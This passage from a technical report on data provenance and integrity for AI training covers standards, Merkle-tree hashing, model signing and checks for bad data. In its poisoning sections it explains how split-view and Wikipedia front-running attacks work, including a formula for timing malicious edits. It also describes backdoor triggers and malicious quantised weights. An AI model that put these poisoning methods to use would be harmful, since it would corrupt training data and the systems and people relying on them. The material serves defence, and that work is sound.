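  Right to use:   own business records; privacy notice, version 7
  Permitted use:  training and testing claims software; no resale
  Personal data:  names, addresses, injury details
  Delete by:      31 December 2030
  Output:         3f9a...c21e (24,000 rows)
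  Signed by:      claims data team

ENTRY 2: MASKING, 3 March 2026
  Input:          3f9a...c21e
  Operation:      replaced names and addresses with codes
  Tool:           mask.py 2.3, settings 90b2...6e14
  Output:         a47d...18f3 (24,000 rows)
  Signed by:      claims data team

ENTRY 3: FILTERING, 3 March 2026
  Input:          a47d...18f3
  Rule:           same claim number and same date
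  Removed:        360 duplicates, listed in 5c10...d9a2
  Output:         b602...4c7d (23,640 rows)
  Signed by:      claims data team

ENTRY 4: RELABELLING, 16 March 2026
  Input:          b602...4c7d
  Operation:      changed 500 labels from "paid" to "fraudulent"
  Instructions:   fraud labelling guide, version 2
  Changes:        old and new labels, listed in 1ee8...730b
  Output:         c95f...a20e (23,640 rows)
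  Signed by:      labelling contractor

ENTRY 5: GENERATION, 18 March 2026
  Inputs:         model weights 77d0...4be1; prompts 08ac...f516;
                  300 example rows from c95f...a20e
  Operation:      wrote 1,200 artificial claims
  Output:         d31b...9c84 (1,200 rows)
  Signed by:      machine learning team

ENTRY 6: MERGING, 18 March 2026
  Inputs:         c95f...a20e; d31b...9c84
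  Operation:      joined files; marked each row "real" or
                  "generated" and added its source entry
  Output:         e81c...07ba (24,840 rows)
  Signed by:      machine learning team

ENTRY 7: APPROVAL, 20 March 2026
  Input:          e81c...07ba
  Approved for:   fine-tuning the claims assistant
  Signed by:      head of claims
```

If the insurer found that the contractor had misread the labelling guide, it could restore the 500 old labels without discarding the other 24,340 rows. It would also need to recheck the 1,200 artificial claims, because the model generated them from relabelled examples.

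Entry 2 describes the masking tool instead of stating that the data is anonymous. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), a report on IBM's trial of those standards, recommends this approach because legal definitions of anonymous data vary.

The insurer's own staff signed every entry except the contractor's. An outside assessor would therefore be relying largely on the insurer's honesty.

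### Formats, fields and signatures

Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 companies, including IBM, Mastercard and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0 of the Data & Trust Alliance standards, published in July 2024. Bobbitt writes in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that the standards cover source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Her list of baseline fields includes a unique identifier, the issuer, dates, storage locations and licensing rules, but no hash or signature. Those fields alone would not reveal that someone had edited the file or the record.

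OASIS, a standards consortium, is developing an open standard from this work. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presented a draft dated 7 May and asked for comments by 12 June. Six of the committee's eight voting members had approved the draft. Their replies in Bobbitt's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026) show that the six work for three companies (Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data), a narrow base for a standard meant for every industry.

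The standard's categories have caused some confusion. In *Help in resolving comment on source/provenance/use on PR#20*, Sparrell (2025) passed on a reviewer's question about why the standard separates "source" from "provenance". A colleague answered that the split came out of more than 55 detailed discussions and was meant to suit technical, legal and business readers.

W3C PROV is better at describing the chain of changes, but it has no dedicated licence field or signature mechanism, so users have to add both.

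SPDX is a format for listing software components, with additional profiles for datasets and AI models. The dataset profile covers the data's type, size, collection method and preparation. SPDX's *Dataset* requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each dataset. The declared licence is the one the supplier states, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author settled on after examining the evidence, so a record can show that the two differ. The profile's own conformance rules do not mention hashes or signatures. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 5962 includes both profiles.

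CycloneDX is a standard for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components, and it can cover machine learning models and their provenance. The current edition is Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Version 2.0 is planned for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. In the new version, each finding comes with its evidence, a level of confidence and the name of the party asserting it, so an auditor's conclusion can be recorded alongside a supplier's. Documents can also be signed. Of the formats compared here, CycloneDX is in theory the best suited to the insurer's disputes with outside suppliers.

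Two other 2026 documents differ on signatures. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partners expanded the minimum fields for a software bill of materials from seven to 17, with additions including hashes and digital signatures. The guidance covers AI systems but isn't binding. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft intended for submission to the international standards bodies, recommends but does not require the provenance field. Its default dataset profile makes a signed list of hashes optional, yet requires enough information to determine whether a given dataset is the one described, which is hard to do reliably without a hash.

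NISO (2026), a US standards body for libraries and publishing, announced a 12-month pilot in October to develop minimum metadata for tracking scholarly content that AI systems retrieve to answer questions. The metadata may eventually be useful for document stores like the insurer's 20,000 policies, but the pilot does not address training data.

| Format | Latest version | Main fields | Hashes and signatures |
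|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance | 1.0.0, July 2024; OASIS draft, May 2026 | Source, lineage, rights, privacy, use | None in the 1.0.0 baseline fields |
| W3C PROV | Recommendation, April 2013 | Entities, activities, agents | Users must add them |
| SPDX dataset and AI profiles | 3.0.1; draft at ISO | Licences, collection, preparation, type of model | Not required by the dataset profile |
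| CycloneDX | ECMA-424, December 2025; 2.0 announced | Components, supplier, licence, pedigree | Signing supported |
| NIST draft template | July 2026 | Identity, composition, provenance, governance | Optional |
| NISO model | Pilot, October 2026 | In development | In development |

CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that support its software bills of materials, and OASIS reports that Hugging Face's model cards, the pages that describe each model, now incorporate the Data & Trust Alliance framework. Neither shows how many datasets have a complete record. IBM found that the standards helped shorten its reviews of new data, but it gave no figure and noted that other improvements made at the same time had also contributed.

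### What audits have found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal experts, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and that their licence information had error rates above 50%.

The group's later audit, in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A licence field can be complete but misleading because whoever assembled the dataset did not include the terms of the original sources.

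Both audits covered public datasets, so the rates may differ for a company's private records. The audits deal mainly with careless or inconsistent documentation, and their figures do not measure how often suppliers deliberately falsify a source.

### Attestream

Records that one organisation keeps about itself are hard to use in a dispute. In *Attestream*, Oda (2026) proposes a shared register for suppliers who sell data in regular instalments, such as daily sensor readings. The data goes directly to the buyer, and the register contains only hashes, identities, times, links and signatures. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

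The supplier registers a hash of the dataset. Once the buyer has downloaded a copy, both parties sign a delivery record, so neither can later deny the delivery. The buyer then registers any model it trains on the data. If the buyer misses the agreed deadline, the software blocks the next delivery. When the buyer passes a model on, the buyer and the recipient both sign. Two parties therefore vouch for each transfer, but only the supplier vouches for the original dataset and only the buyer vouches for the training.

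Oda measured the cost over 100 test rounds on a local installation. A full round used about 657,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. At the prices Oda assumed, a round costs about $13 on the main Ethereum network or $0.13 on a rollup, a cheaper network built on top of it. Daily deliveries to one buyer would cost about $4,800 a year on the main network or $47 on a rollup.

The software cannot verify that a registered hash belongs to a real model. A buyer who wanted to keep receiving data could register a meaningless hash for about $3.54 on the main network, or less than four cents on a rollup.

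Attestream also gives each buyer a slightly different copy so that the supplier can trace leaks. In one test, it shifted map coordinates by around 55 metres. The buyer's file therefore does not match the hash the supplier registered at the start, so the buyer has to trust that the supplier made no other changes.

Oda notes that signed receipts in an audited database could replace the blockchain. Such a database would probably be enough for a supplier and buyer who can agree on an auditor. A standards body would also need to consider the Japanese patent on the delivery-blocking mechanism, which Oda co-invented.

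### When the first entry is false

Suppose the broker used a language model to invent the 12,000 repair invoices. The broker writes a first entry with the names of real garages, a plausible date and a suitable licence, then hashes the file and signs the entry. The insurer adds accurate entries for everything it does next. Every field is complete and every signature is valid, but the invoices are fake. Validation software can confirm that the licence field has a value, but not that any garage agreed to the licence.

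Signing at the source makes this fraud harder. If each garage signed its invoices as it issued them, the broker could not forge one without that garage's private key. The broker could still invent garages, so somebody would have to link the keys to registered businesses. A real garage could also sign an inflated invoice. Source signatures help only with new data, since a garage that signed a 2023 invoice today would be relying on its own old files.

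A buyer of public web data can compare a page in the dataset with a copy made at about the same time by an archive that has no stake in the sale. If the two match, the supplier probably did not alter the page later, but the archive may have copied it during an attack, as with the malicious Wikipedia edits described earlier.

No public archive holds private invoices, so the insurer would have to check them with the garages. If 5% of the invoices were false and it checked 60 at random, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only ten of the 12,000 were false, the same check would have about a 5% chance of finding any. Spot checks can expose a largely invented dataset but are poor at catching a few planted records.

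Supplier liability gives the broker a reason to tell the truth. The contract could require the broker to guarantee the first entry, allow audits and pay compensation if the entry is false. To deter a purely self-interested broker, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed the gain from lying. With a gain of €50,000 and a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than €500,000. A small broker may not have that much, so the insurer might ask for a deposit or proof of liability cover.

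Source signatures provide the strongest evidence of the three, but few existing datasets have them. For data a company buys today, spot checks backed by a liability clause are the more realistic protection.

### Privacy, trade secrets and deletion

A detailed record can reveal information that people have good reason to keep private. The broker's list of garages may be its main commercial asset, and the insurer's record identifies an employee. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documentation, and expect internal records to be more thorough. They also warn that compiling the documentation can let staff re-identify people in the data, or move sensitive material somewhere less protected.

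One solution is for the supplier to publish a short extract and show the full record only to an assessor who has agreed to confidentiality. If the supplier publishes a hash of the full record with the extract, the assessor can check that the supplier has not changed the record since, while the public learns almost nothing from the hash.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a full history. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in many circumstances, with exceptions such as legal duties to keep records. If the insurer saves every version of its file, one customer's claim may appear in the original export, the masked copy, the filtered copy and the final training set, so deleting only the latest copy would leave the others.

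The insurer should therefore keep personal data out of the permanent log and record only hashes, counts and descriptions of changes. A hash can still leak information if the hashed data is short and predictable. Anyone with a list of policy numbers could hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the insurer can add a secret random value to each claim before hashing it, and destroy the value when it deletes the claim.

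After a deletion, the insurer adds an entry with the date, the number of rows removed and the new file's hash. Once every copy of the old file is gone, nobody can recompute its hash, so the earlier entries can be checked only by their signatures. This loses evidence, but a standard that required companies to keep all training data permanently would put many of them in conflict with data protection law. A better standard would require a lasting log of changes and limit how long companies keep the data.

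The record also makes it easier to delete a customer's claim, because it shows the insurer which files contain it. Deleting the claim does not remove its influence from models already trained on those files, but the insurer can use the record to identify those models.

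## Detecting changes to datasets and model files

The hashes in a provenance record reveal changes only when someone recomputes them and compares the results. With a single hash for its whole training file, the insurer could tell that the file had changed, but not whether someone had rewritten 500 claims or added a blank line at the end. Engineers therefore hash each record separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that one signature covers them all.

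### From single records to a signed root

The insurer first writes each of its 100,000 claim records in a fixed form, with the same field order, date format and character encoding, and hashes it with SHA-256. Without a fixed form, a database upgrade that swapped two columns would change every hash. Claims are short and easy to guess, so each record also gets the secret random value described earlier.

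A program then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. With four records the tree looks like this, where H is the hash function:

```
h1 = H(0, record 1)      h2 = H(0, record 2)
h3 = H(0, record 3)      h4 = H(0, record 4)

h12 = H(1, h1, h2)       h34 = H(1, h3, h4)

root = H(1, h12, h34)
```

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes records from pairs of hashes, so nobody can present a pair as a record. Any change to record 3 changes h3, h34 and the root. Two people with different roots can compare h12 and h34, then compare the hashes under whichever differs, to find the altered record without exchanging the data.

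The tree also allows a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. For record 3, the proof is h4 and h12. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with h4 and then with h12, and compares the outcome with the signed root. Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. The insurer's 100,000 records need 17 levels, because 16 hold only 65,536, so a proof takes 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. For a billion web documents, it would take 960 bytes. An auditor with one disputed claim could confirm that it was in the approved dataset without seeing the other 99,999, but would need other evidence to show that the insurer trained on that dataset.

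The head of claims signs the root together with the dataset's name, version, date and number of records, and the insurer submits the signed statement to a transparency log. The log is a Merkle tree, and its operator may only add to it. Anyone who kept an old root of the log can ask for a short proof that the present tree still contains every earlier entry. A data broker that gave two customers different files, both labelled version 4, would have to log two conflicting statements or leave one customer without proof of an entry. Nobody will notice the conflict without checking, so companies that rely on a log also need a program that checks it for unexpected entries.

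Recipients should check the data on download and again each time a program loads it, because someone may have altered it on disk in between. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, give the example of an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance.

A program that is downloading millions of linked items can drop any item that doesn't match and carry on. The insurer's approved file should never change, so a mismatch should stop the job while staff restore the last good copy. If the software only logs a warning and continues, it will still use the tampered file.

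### Two cheap attacks on web data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could poison datasets that lacked these checks. They studied split-view poisoning in ten image datasets. In this attack, someone buys lapsed web domains that hosted a dataset's pictures and replaces the pictures. For each dataset they bought six domains and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. To filter these out, they counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a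 bad picture.

At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, and the team's own poisoning tests succeeded with far less. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost under $1,000 in total. The researchers also looked for signs of earlier attacks. They found a single suspicious domain in one dataset, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

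Their other attack, front-running, is the malicious editing of Wikipedia just before a snapshot, and it depends on timing. The snapshot software copied articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach an article:

copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

If the software reached an article five hours into the previous run, it would reach it about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy on average, and about 32% of reversals took longer than that. Allowing for edits that came too late or too early, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the median was 8.2%. The team based these estimates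 on past activity and made no edits. Wikipedia's blocks and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning if the curator computes them before the images are altered, but they don't prevent front-running, because the curator's own copy already contains the malicious edit. The defence against front-running is to allow more time for malicious edits to be caught. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single malicious edit. Holding a snapshot back for review and then applying trusted editors' corrections would protect more. Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending this review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

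A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash. The NSA guidance suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so an attacker would have to compromise many sites instead of one.

### What curators have changed since

Six of the ten datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. The table covers seven of the ten and three released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings.

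| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On lapsed domains | Hashes of image content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | No |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | Added after the warning |
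| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | Perceptual hashes only |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | No |

A perceptual hash stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture, but an attacker can build a poisoned image with the same hash as the original. The curators of LAION's largest dataset published cryptographic hashes of the text of each picture's web address and caption, which can't detect that someone has swapped the picture itself.

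Publishing hashes is also not enough, because users have to check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, Carlini and colleagues found just one that could check them. For the larger datasets, they added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they received, but users still have to switch it on.

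People who don't check hashes may have a reason. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the rest. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still online to guard against poisoning that might not have happened. That loss explains why the NSA guidance also asks curators to re-download their data periodically, inspect whatever has changed, and remove or flag it. A curator who confirms that a resized image is harmless can publish a new hash so that the image stays usable.

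Wikimedia has also changed its snapshots, apparently for reasons other than poisoning. It dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now describes the snapshots as monthly, so an attacker has half as many chances a year to poison one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the aim as guaranteeing levels of service, without mentioning poisoning.

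The new system draws on a continuous stream of page changes, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* set a target delay of at most two days. A defence against front-running instead needs a minimum delay and a rule for applying corrections made during it. The old software also still produces one important file, "pages-articles", which contains the text of current articles and is where people who train language models on Wikipedia commonly start. An engineer said in the task discussion that there was no plan to remove that job from the old system.

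### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, including weights, settings and a vocabulary. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing such a folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025).

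The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list of file names with their hashes. The publisher signs the manifest, and the program stores the result in a separate file, so the model does not change. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest is the innermost of several layers. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a recipient needs for verification, such as a certificate. To verify the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the accompanying software, the signed statement may later include information from the model card. This would stop someone from attaching a flattering description to a genuine model.

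A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to look after a key for years. With Sigstore, signing takes these steps:

1. The signer's computer creates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms the account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the account to the public key and expires within minutes.
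4. The computer signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the event in its public transparency log.

Woodruff (2023) gives an example of signing a small text file. The program produces a signature, a certificate containing the public key and, optionally, a copy of the log evidence. The copy lets a recipient verify the file without contacting the log, which would suit an insurer whose servers have no internet connection.

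The recipient has to decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the version 1.0 software, whose verification command takes both the expected identity and the login provider. A signature from the impostor who copied OpenAI's privacy filter would have failed this check if the user had known which account OpenAI signs with. Publishers therefore need to announce their signing identity somewhere other than the download page, as with bare hashes.

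Adoption has begun at the large platforms. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also integrated the specification into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data. If the publisher of the insurer's model does not sign it, the insurer can inspect the download and sign its own copy on arrival. That signature lets the insurer detect later changes to the model but provides no evidence about its earlier history.

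Even a publisher's signature may come too late to detect tampering. OpenSSF notes that model-sharing sites give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. If an intruder replaces the weights between the end of training and the upload, the publisher will sign the replacement. The training program should sign the weights as soon as it writes them, and the release team should check that signature before adding its own.

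### Hashing large models on graphics processors

Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, usually on the central processor (CPU), whereas models run on graphics processors (GPUs). Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Current models can be hundreds of times larger.

Their system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the GPU. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one place first would take as much extra memory as the model itself, which is 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest design reads the layers where they are and needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory. With the hash function SHA-3, it was 269 times as fast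 as hashing on the CPU. The gain with SHA-256 was much smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times on their main test machine and up to 52 times on a data-centre GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Users of a standard that specifies SHA-256 can therefore expect speedups nearer to 30 times than to 269.

Datasets need another method, since training programs shuffle the records and a Merkle root depends on their order. Sentry hashes each record and adds up the hashes for each supplier, using a method that gives the same total in any order. In the researchers' tests with small batches of text, this check took 5% of data preparation time, compared with 76% on a CPU. However, the total is complete only after the last record, so a program that trains as it reads will already have learned from a poisoned record when the check fails, and the insurer would have to discard that training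 run.

A cryptographer should also examine the method of adding hashes before anyone standardises it. Sentry uses totals of 64 bytes, while the Facebook software it follows normally uses 2,048 bytes or more. Known attacks need much less computation when the totals are shorter.

Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry works only on NVIDIA hardware. Sentry's hash covers the weights in memory rather than the bytes of the files, so a publisher who already uses OpenSSF's format would also have to compute and sign that hash.

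In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) focus more on the gap between checking a model and using it. If a CPU verifies a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker may be able to alter the copy on the way. The researchers propose hashing the model on the GPU where it will run, inside a trusted execution environment that covers both the CPU and the GPU. For models too large for GPU memory, the program loads and hashes one piece at a time and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes.

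Much of this is still a plan, and the protection against tampering depends on an Intel feature that is itself planned. The paper has no table of measured speeds and states only that the time to check a 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds. It also claims that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That may be possible for data already in GPU memory, but the connection it describes between the processors carries 32 gigabytes a second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds.

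The paper's sample code contains the gap the paper warns about. The program opens the model file to hash it, then opens the same path again to load it, so someone could replace the file in between. If the caller supplies no signing keys, the program also reports the model as verified without comparing its hash with anything. An assessor who checked only that a verification function existed would pass this code. A safer program reads the file into protected memory once, then checks and loads those same bytes.

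The insurer probably doesn't need a GPU for this. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, a rate of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a 16-gigabyte model takes 6 to 12 seconds. The delay hardly matters to a company that loads the model once a morning, but it matters more to a cloud provider that starts hundreds of copies an hour.

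### Adapters, quantised copies and merged models

Most organisations modify a publisher's signed model before running it, by fine-tuning it, shrinking it or combining it with others. Each change produces new files whose hashes don't match the originals, so a mismatch alone can't distinguish a legitimate change from an attacker's. The changed model therefore needs a new signed statement that connects it to the original.

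| Change | What still matches the publisher's signature | What the new statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The base model | Hashes of base and adapter, and how to combine them |
| Fine-tuning of some layers | The untouched layers, if the publisher signed a hash for each | The parent's hash and a list of changed layers |
| Quantised copy | Usually only side files such as the vocabulary | The parent's hash, the tool, its version and its settings |
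| Merged model | No weights | Every parent's hash, the method and the proportions |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model when the model runs. If the insurer signs the two separately, an attacker could combine a genuine adapter with a genuine but older base model, and both signatures would pass. The insurer can prevent this by using a single signature that covers both files.

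Sentry can produce a hash for each layer, which helps when fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. For an image model with 932 layers, the list of hashes took up 294 kilobytes, about 0.1% of the model's size. A model with 930 matching layers may still be unsafe, since the two altered layers can change any answer.

Quantisation rewrites nearly every weight, and many users download quantised copies made by strangers. Sharif cites research in which attackers planted malicious weights in quantised models with 88.7% success while the models passed standard security checks. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, Sharif proposes signing the quantised weights as well as the full-precision ones. Ideally, the original publisher would release and sign the common quantised versions. If it doesn't, a user can repeat the conversion from the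 signed original with the same tool and settings, then compare hashes. This works only if the tool gives identical output every time, so a standard could usefully require anyone who converts a model to state whether their tool does. Merged models can be checked the same way, because merging is mostly arithmetic on the parent models' weights.

### Stolen keys, old versions and files that run code

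A thief with a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore reduces this risk by discarding keys after minutes, but attackers can then target the login account instead. Companies that keep long-lived keys usually store them in dedicated hardware that signs on request and never releases the key. Sentry instead copies the private key into GPU memory to speed up signing. Since this saves only milliseconds and a publisher signs perhaps once a week, the insurer would do better to hash on the GPU and sign elsewhere.

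If a signing key is stolen, the publisher has to revoke it without discrediting everything signed with it. A transparency log helps by showing which signatures were made before the theft. A dishonest employee with permission to sign is harder to stop, and the usual safeguard is to require a second person's signature on each release.

An intruder can also attack without a key. Suppose the insurer finds that version 3 of its model approves forged invoices, and replaces it with version 4. If an intruder puts version 3 back, it will pass every check because the insurer signed it. To prevent such a rollback, the signed statement should include a version number, and the loading program should reject anything below the highest number it has accepted. The program also needs a regular signed notice of the current version, with an expiry date, or an intruder could block the announcement of version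 4. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker who controls the computer's clock can make expired signatures look valid, so the time has to come from a trusted source. When staff need to go back to an old model, they should sign a new approval with a new number.

Some model files can give an attacker control of the computer that opens them. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. A program that opens a malicious pickle file may run those instructions before reading any of the model's weights. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default, but users can turn the restriction off. Safetensors, a newer format, contains only numbers and a short description of their layout.

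OpenSSF's specification supports any model format, as HiddenLayer points out, so a dangerous pickle file can have a valid signature. Sentry checks weights once they are in GPU memory, by which time any code hidden in a pickle file has already run. The insurer should therefore verify the file before opening it and accept only formats that cannot contain code. It should also refuse to run scripts that come with a model, because the fake privacy filter did its damage through a script, which no choice of weight format would have prevented.

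### Signatures that have to last

The signature on a dataset behind a long-lived medical or insurance system may be needed as evidence in court in 2045, while a signature on this month's test model can become weak in ten years without harming anyone. By 2045, a large quantum computer might be able to derive private keys from public ones for ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method that Sentry uses. Someone could then sign a new file and date it 2026. A transparency log limits this fraud because the forger would also need a log entry from 2026, and independent copies of the log's old roots would show that there was none. SHA-256 should remain secure against quantum computers, with a reduced but adequate margin.

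The NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures. NIST's main standard for these is ML-DSA, whose security relies on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

A better method for solving lattice problems could weaken ML-DSA without weakening SLH-DSA, so a signature that has to stay secure for decades should not depend on ML-DSA alone.

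Signing with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA adds little data here because the insurer needs to sign only the root of the Merkle tree. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856, compared with 64 for common ECDSA. Signing all 100,000 claim records separately with SLH-DSA would add 786 megabytes. For data that must remain checkable for decades, the insurer can sign the root with both methods and require both signatures to pass, so a forger would have to break both lattice-based and hash-based cryptography. ML-DSA alone is enough for a model that the insurer replaces every year.

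## Finding errors and poison in data of known origin

If a garage signs an invoice that gives a car's mileage in the wrong unit, the signature and hash will still pass every check. Data of known origin can be bad because the source made a mistake, because an intruder got into its systems before it signed, or because its website lets strangers add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion pages, where an honest site owner serves whatever visitors write. They concluded that attackers could poison web-scale training data this way. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how much planted text remains in the training data after crawling and the developer's cleaning.

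### Checks in order of cost

The insurer can run cheap automatic checks on every record and save people's time for whatever is left. A sensible order is:

1. **Format and units.** A program holds back any record with an impossible date, a negative payment or a distance without a unit.
2. **Duplicates.** Exact copies have the same hash, but near-copies differ in spelling or layout and need fuzzy matching. An attacker may submit one false claim twenty times with small changes to give it more weight.
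3. **Labels.** Similar claims should have similar labels. A second person can also label a sample without seeing the first person's answers.
4. **Statistical outliers.** Software flags records that are far from the rest, such as a windscreen repair for €40,000.
5. **Triggers.** A trigger is a word or pattern that activates a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a trained model. A search looks for odd strings that nearly always occur with the same label or response.
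6. **Human sampling.** Somebody who knows the subject reads records chosen at random.
7. **Tests of the trained model.** These look for the effects of poison that got past everything else.

Staff should check units of measurement first, because a column that mixes miles and kilometres makes any later statistic based on it unreliable. They should remove duplicates before setting aside test records, or the model may be tested on records it saw in training.

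The NSA guidance advises organisations to sanitise data before every round of training or fine-tuning, and to use anomaly detection to identify and remove suspicious records. Automatic removal is risky for an insurer because a genuine €400,000 flood claim is also an outlier, and a model trained without such claims will handle them badly. It would be safer to hold outliers for review and delete only those found to be wrong.

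### Miles, kilometres and sudden changes

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a working system receives. The agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But drift can also be abrupt, as in their own first example, a data feed whose units change from miles to kilometres.

Suppose a company that tracks insured cars sends the insurer their annual mileages. After a software update, the company's system reports distances in kilometres, so a car that drove 12,000 miles appears as 19,312. The company signs the feed as usual, and the number passes a test that accepts anything from 0 to 100,000. Someone applying the agencies' rule would suspect an attacker.

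The pattern across records is better evidence of the cause than the speed of the change. In a unit fault, every value from one supplier rises by the same factor, 1.609, at once, while the other fields stay the same. An attacker usually wants a particular result and would have more reason to alter selected records, such as the claims from one garage. The pattern is not proof, because an attacker could multiply a whole feed by 1.609 to make the change look like a mistake. The insurer should therefore hold the new data first, then call a known contact at the supplier to find the cause.

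The rule also fails for gradual changes. If the tracking devices install the update over six weeks, the average mileage rises gradually and the fault looks like drift in driving habits. A dishonest employee who adds two false claims a week will have planted 104 in a year without any sudden jump. Backdoors are even harder to detect because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so a graph of its accuracy may show no change. The rule can help staff decide what to investigate first, but it is too unreliable to justify closing an investigation.

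Unit faults are fairly easy to prevent. Each record can include its unit in a separate field, and the loading program can reject records whose unit is missing or unexpected. For feeds without such a field, a program can compare each supplier's daily median with the previous month's and raise an alarm if the ratio is close to 1.609, the number of kilometres in a mile, or its inverse, 0.621.

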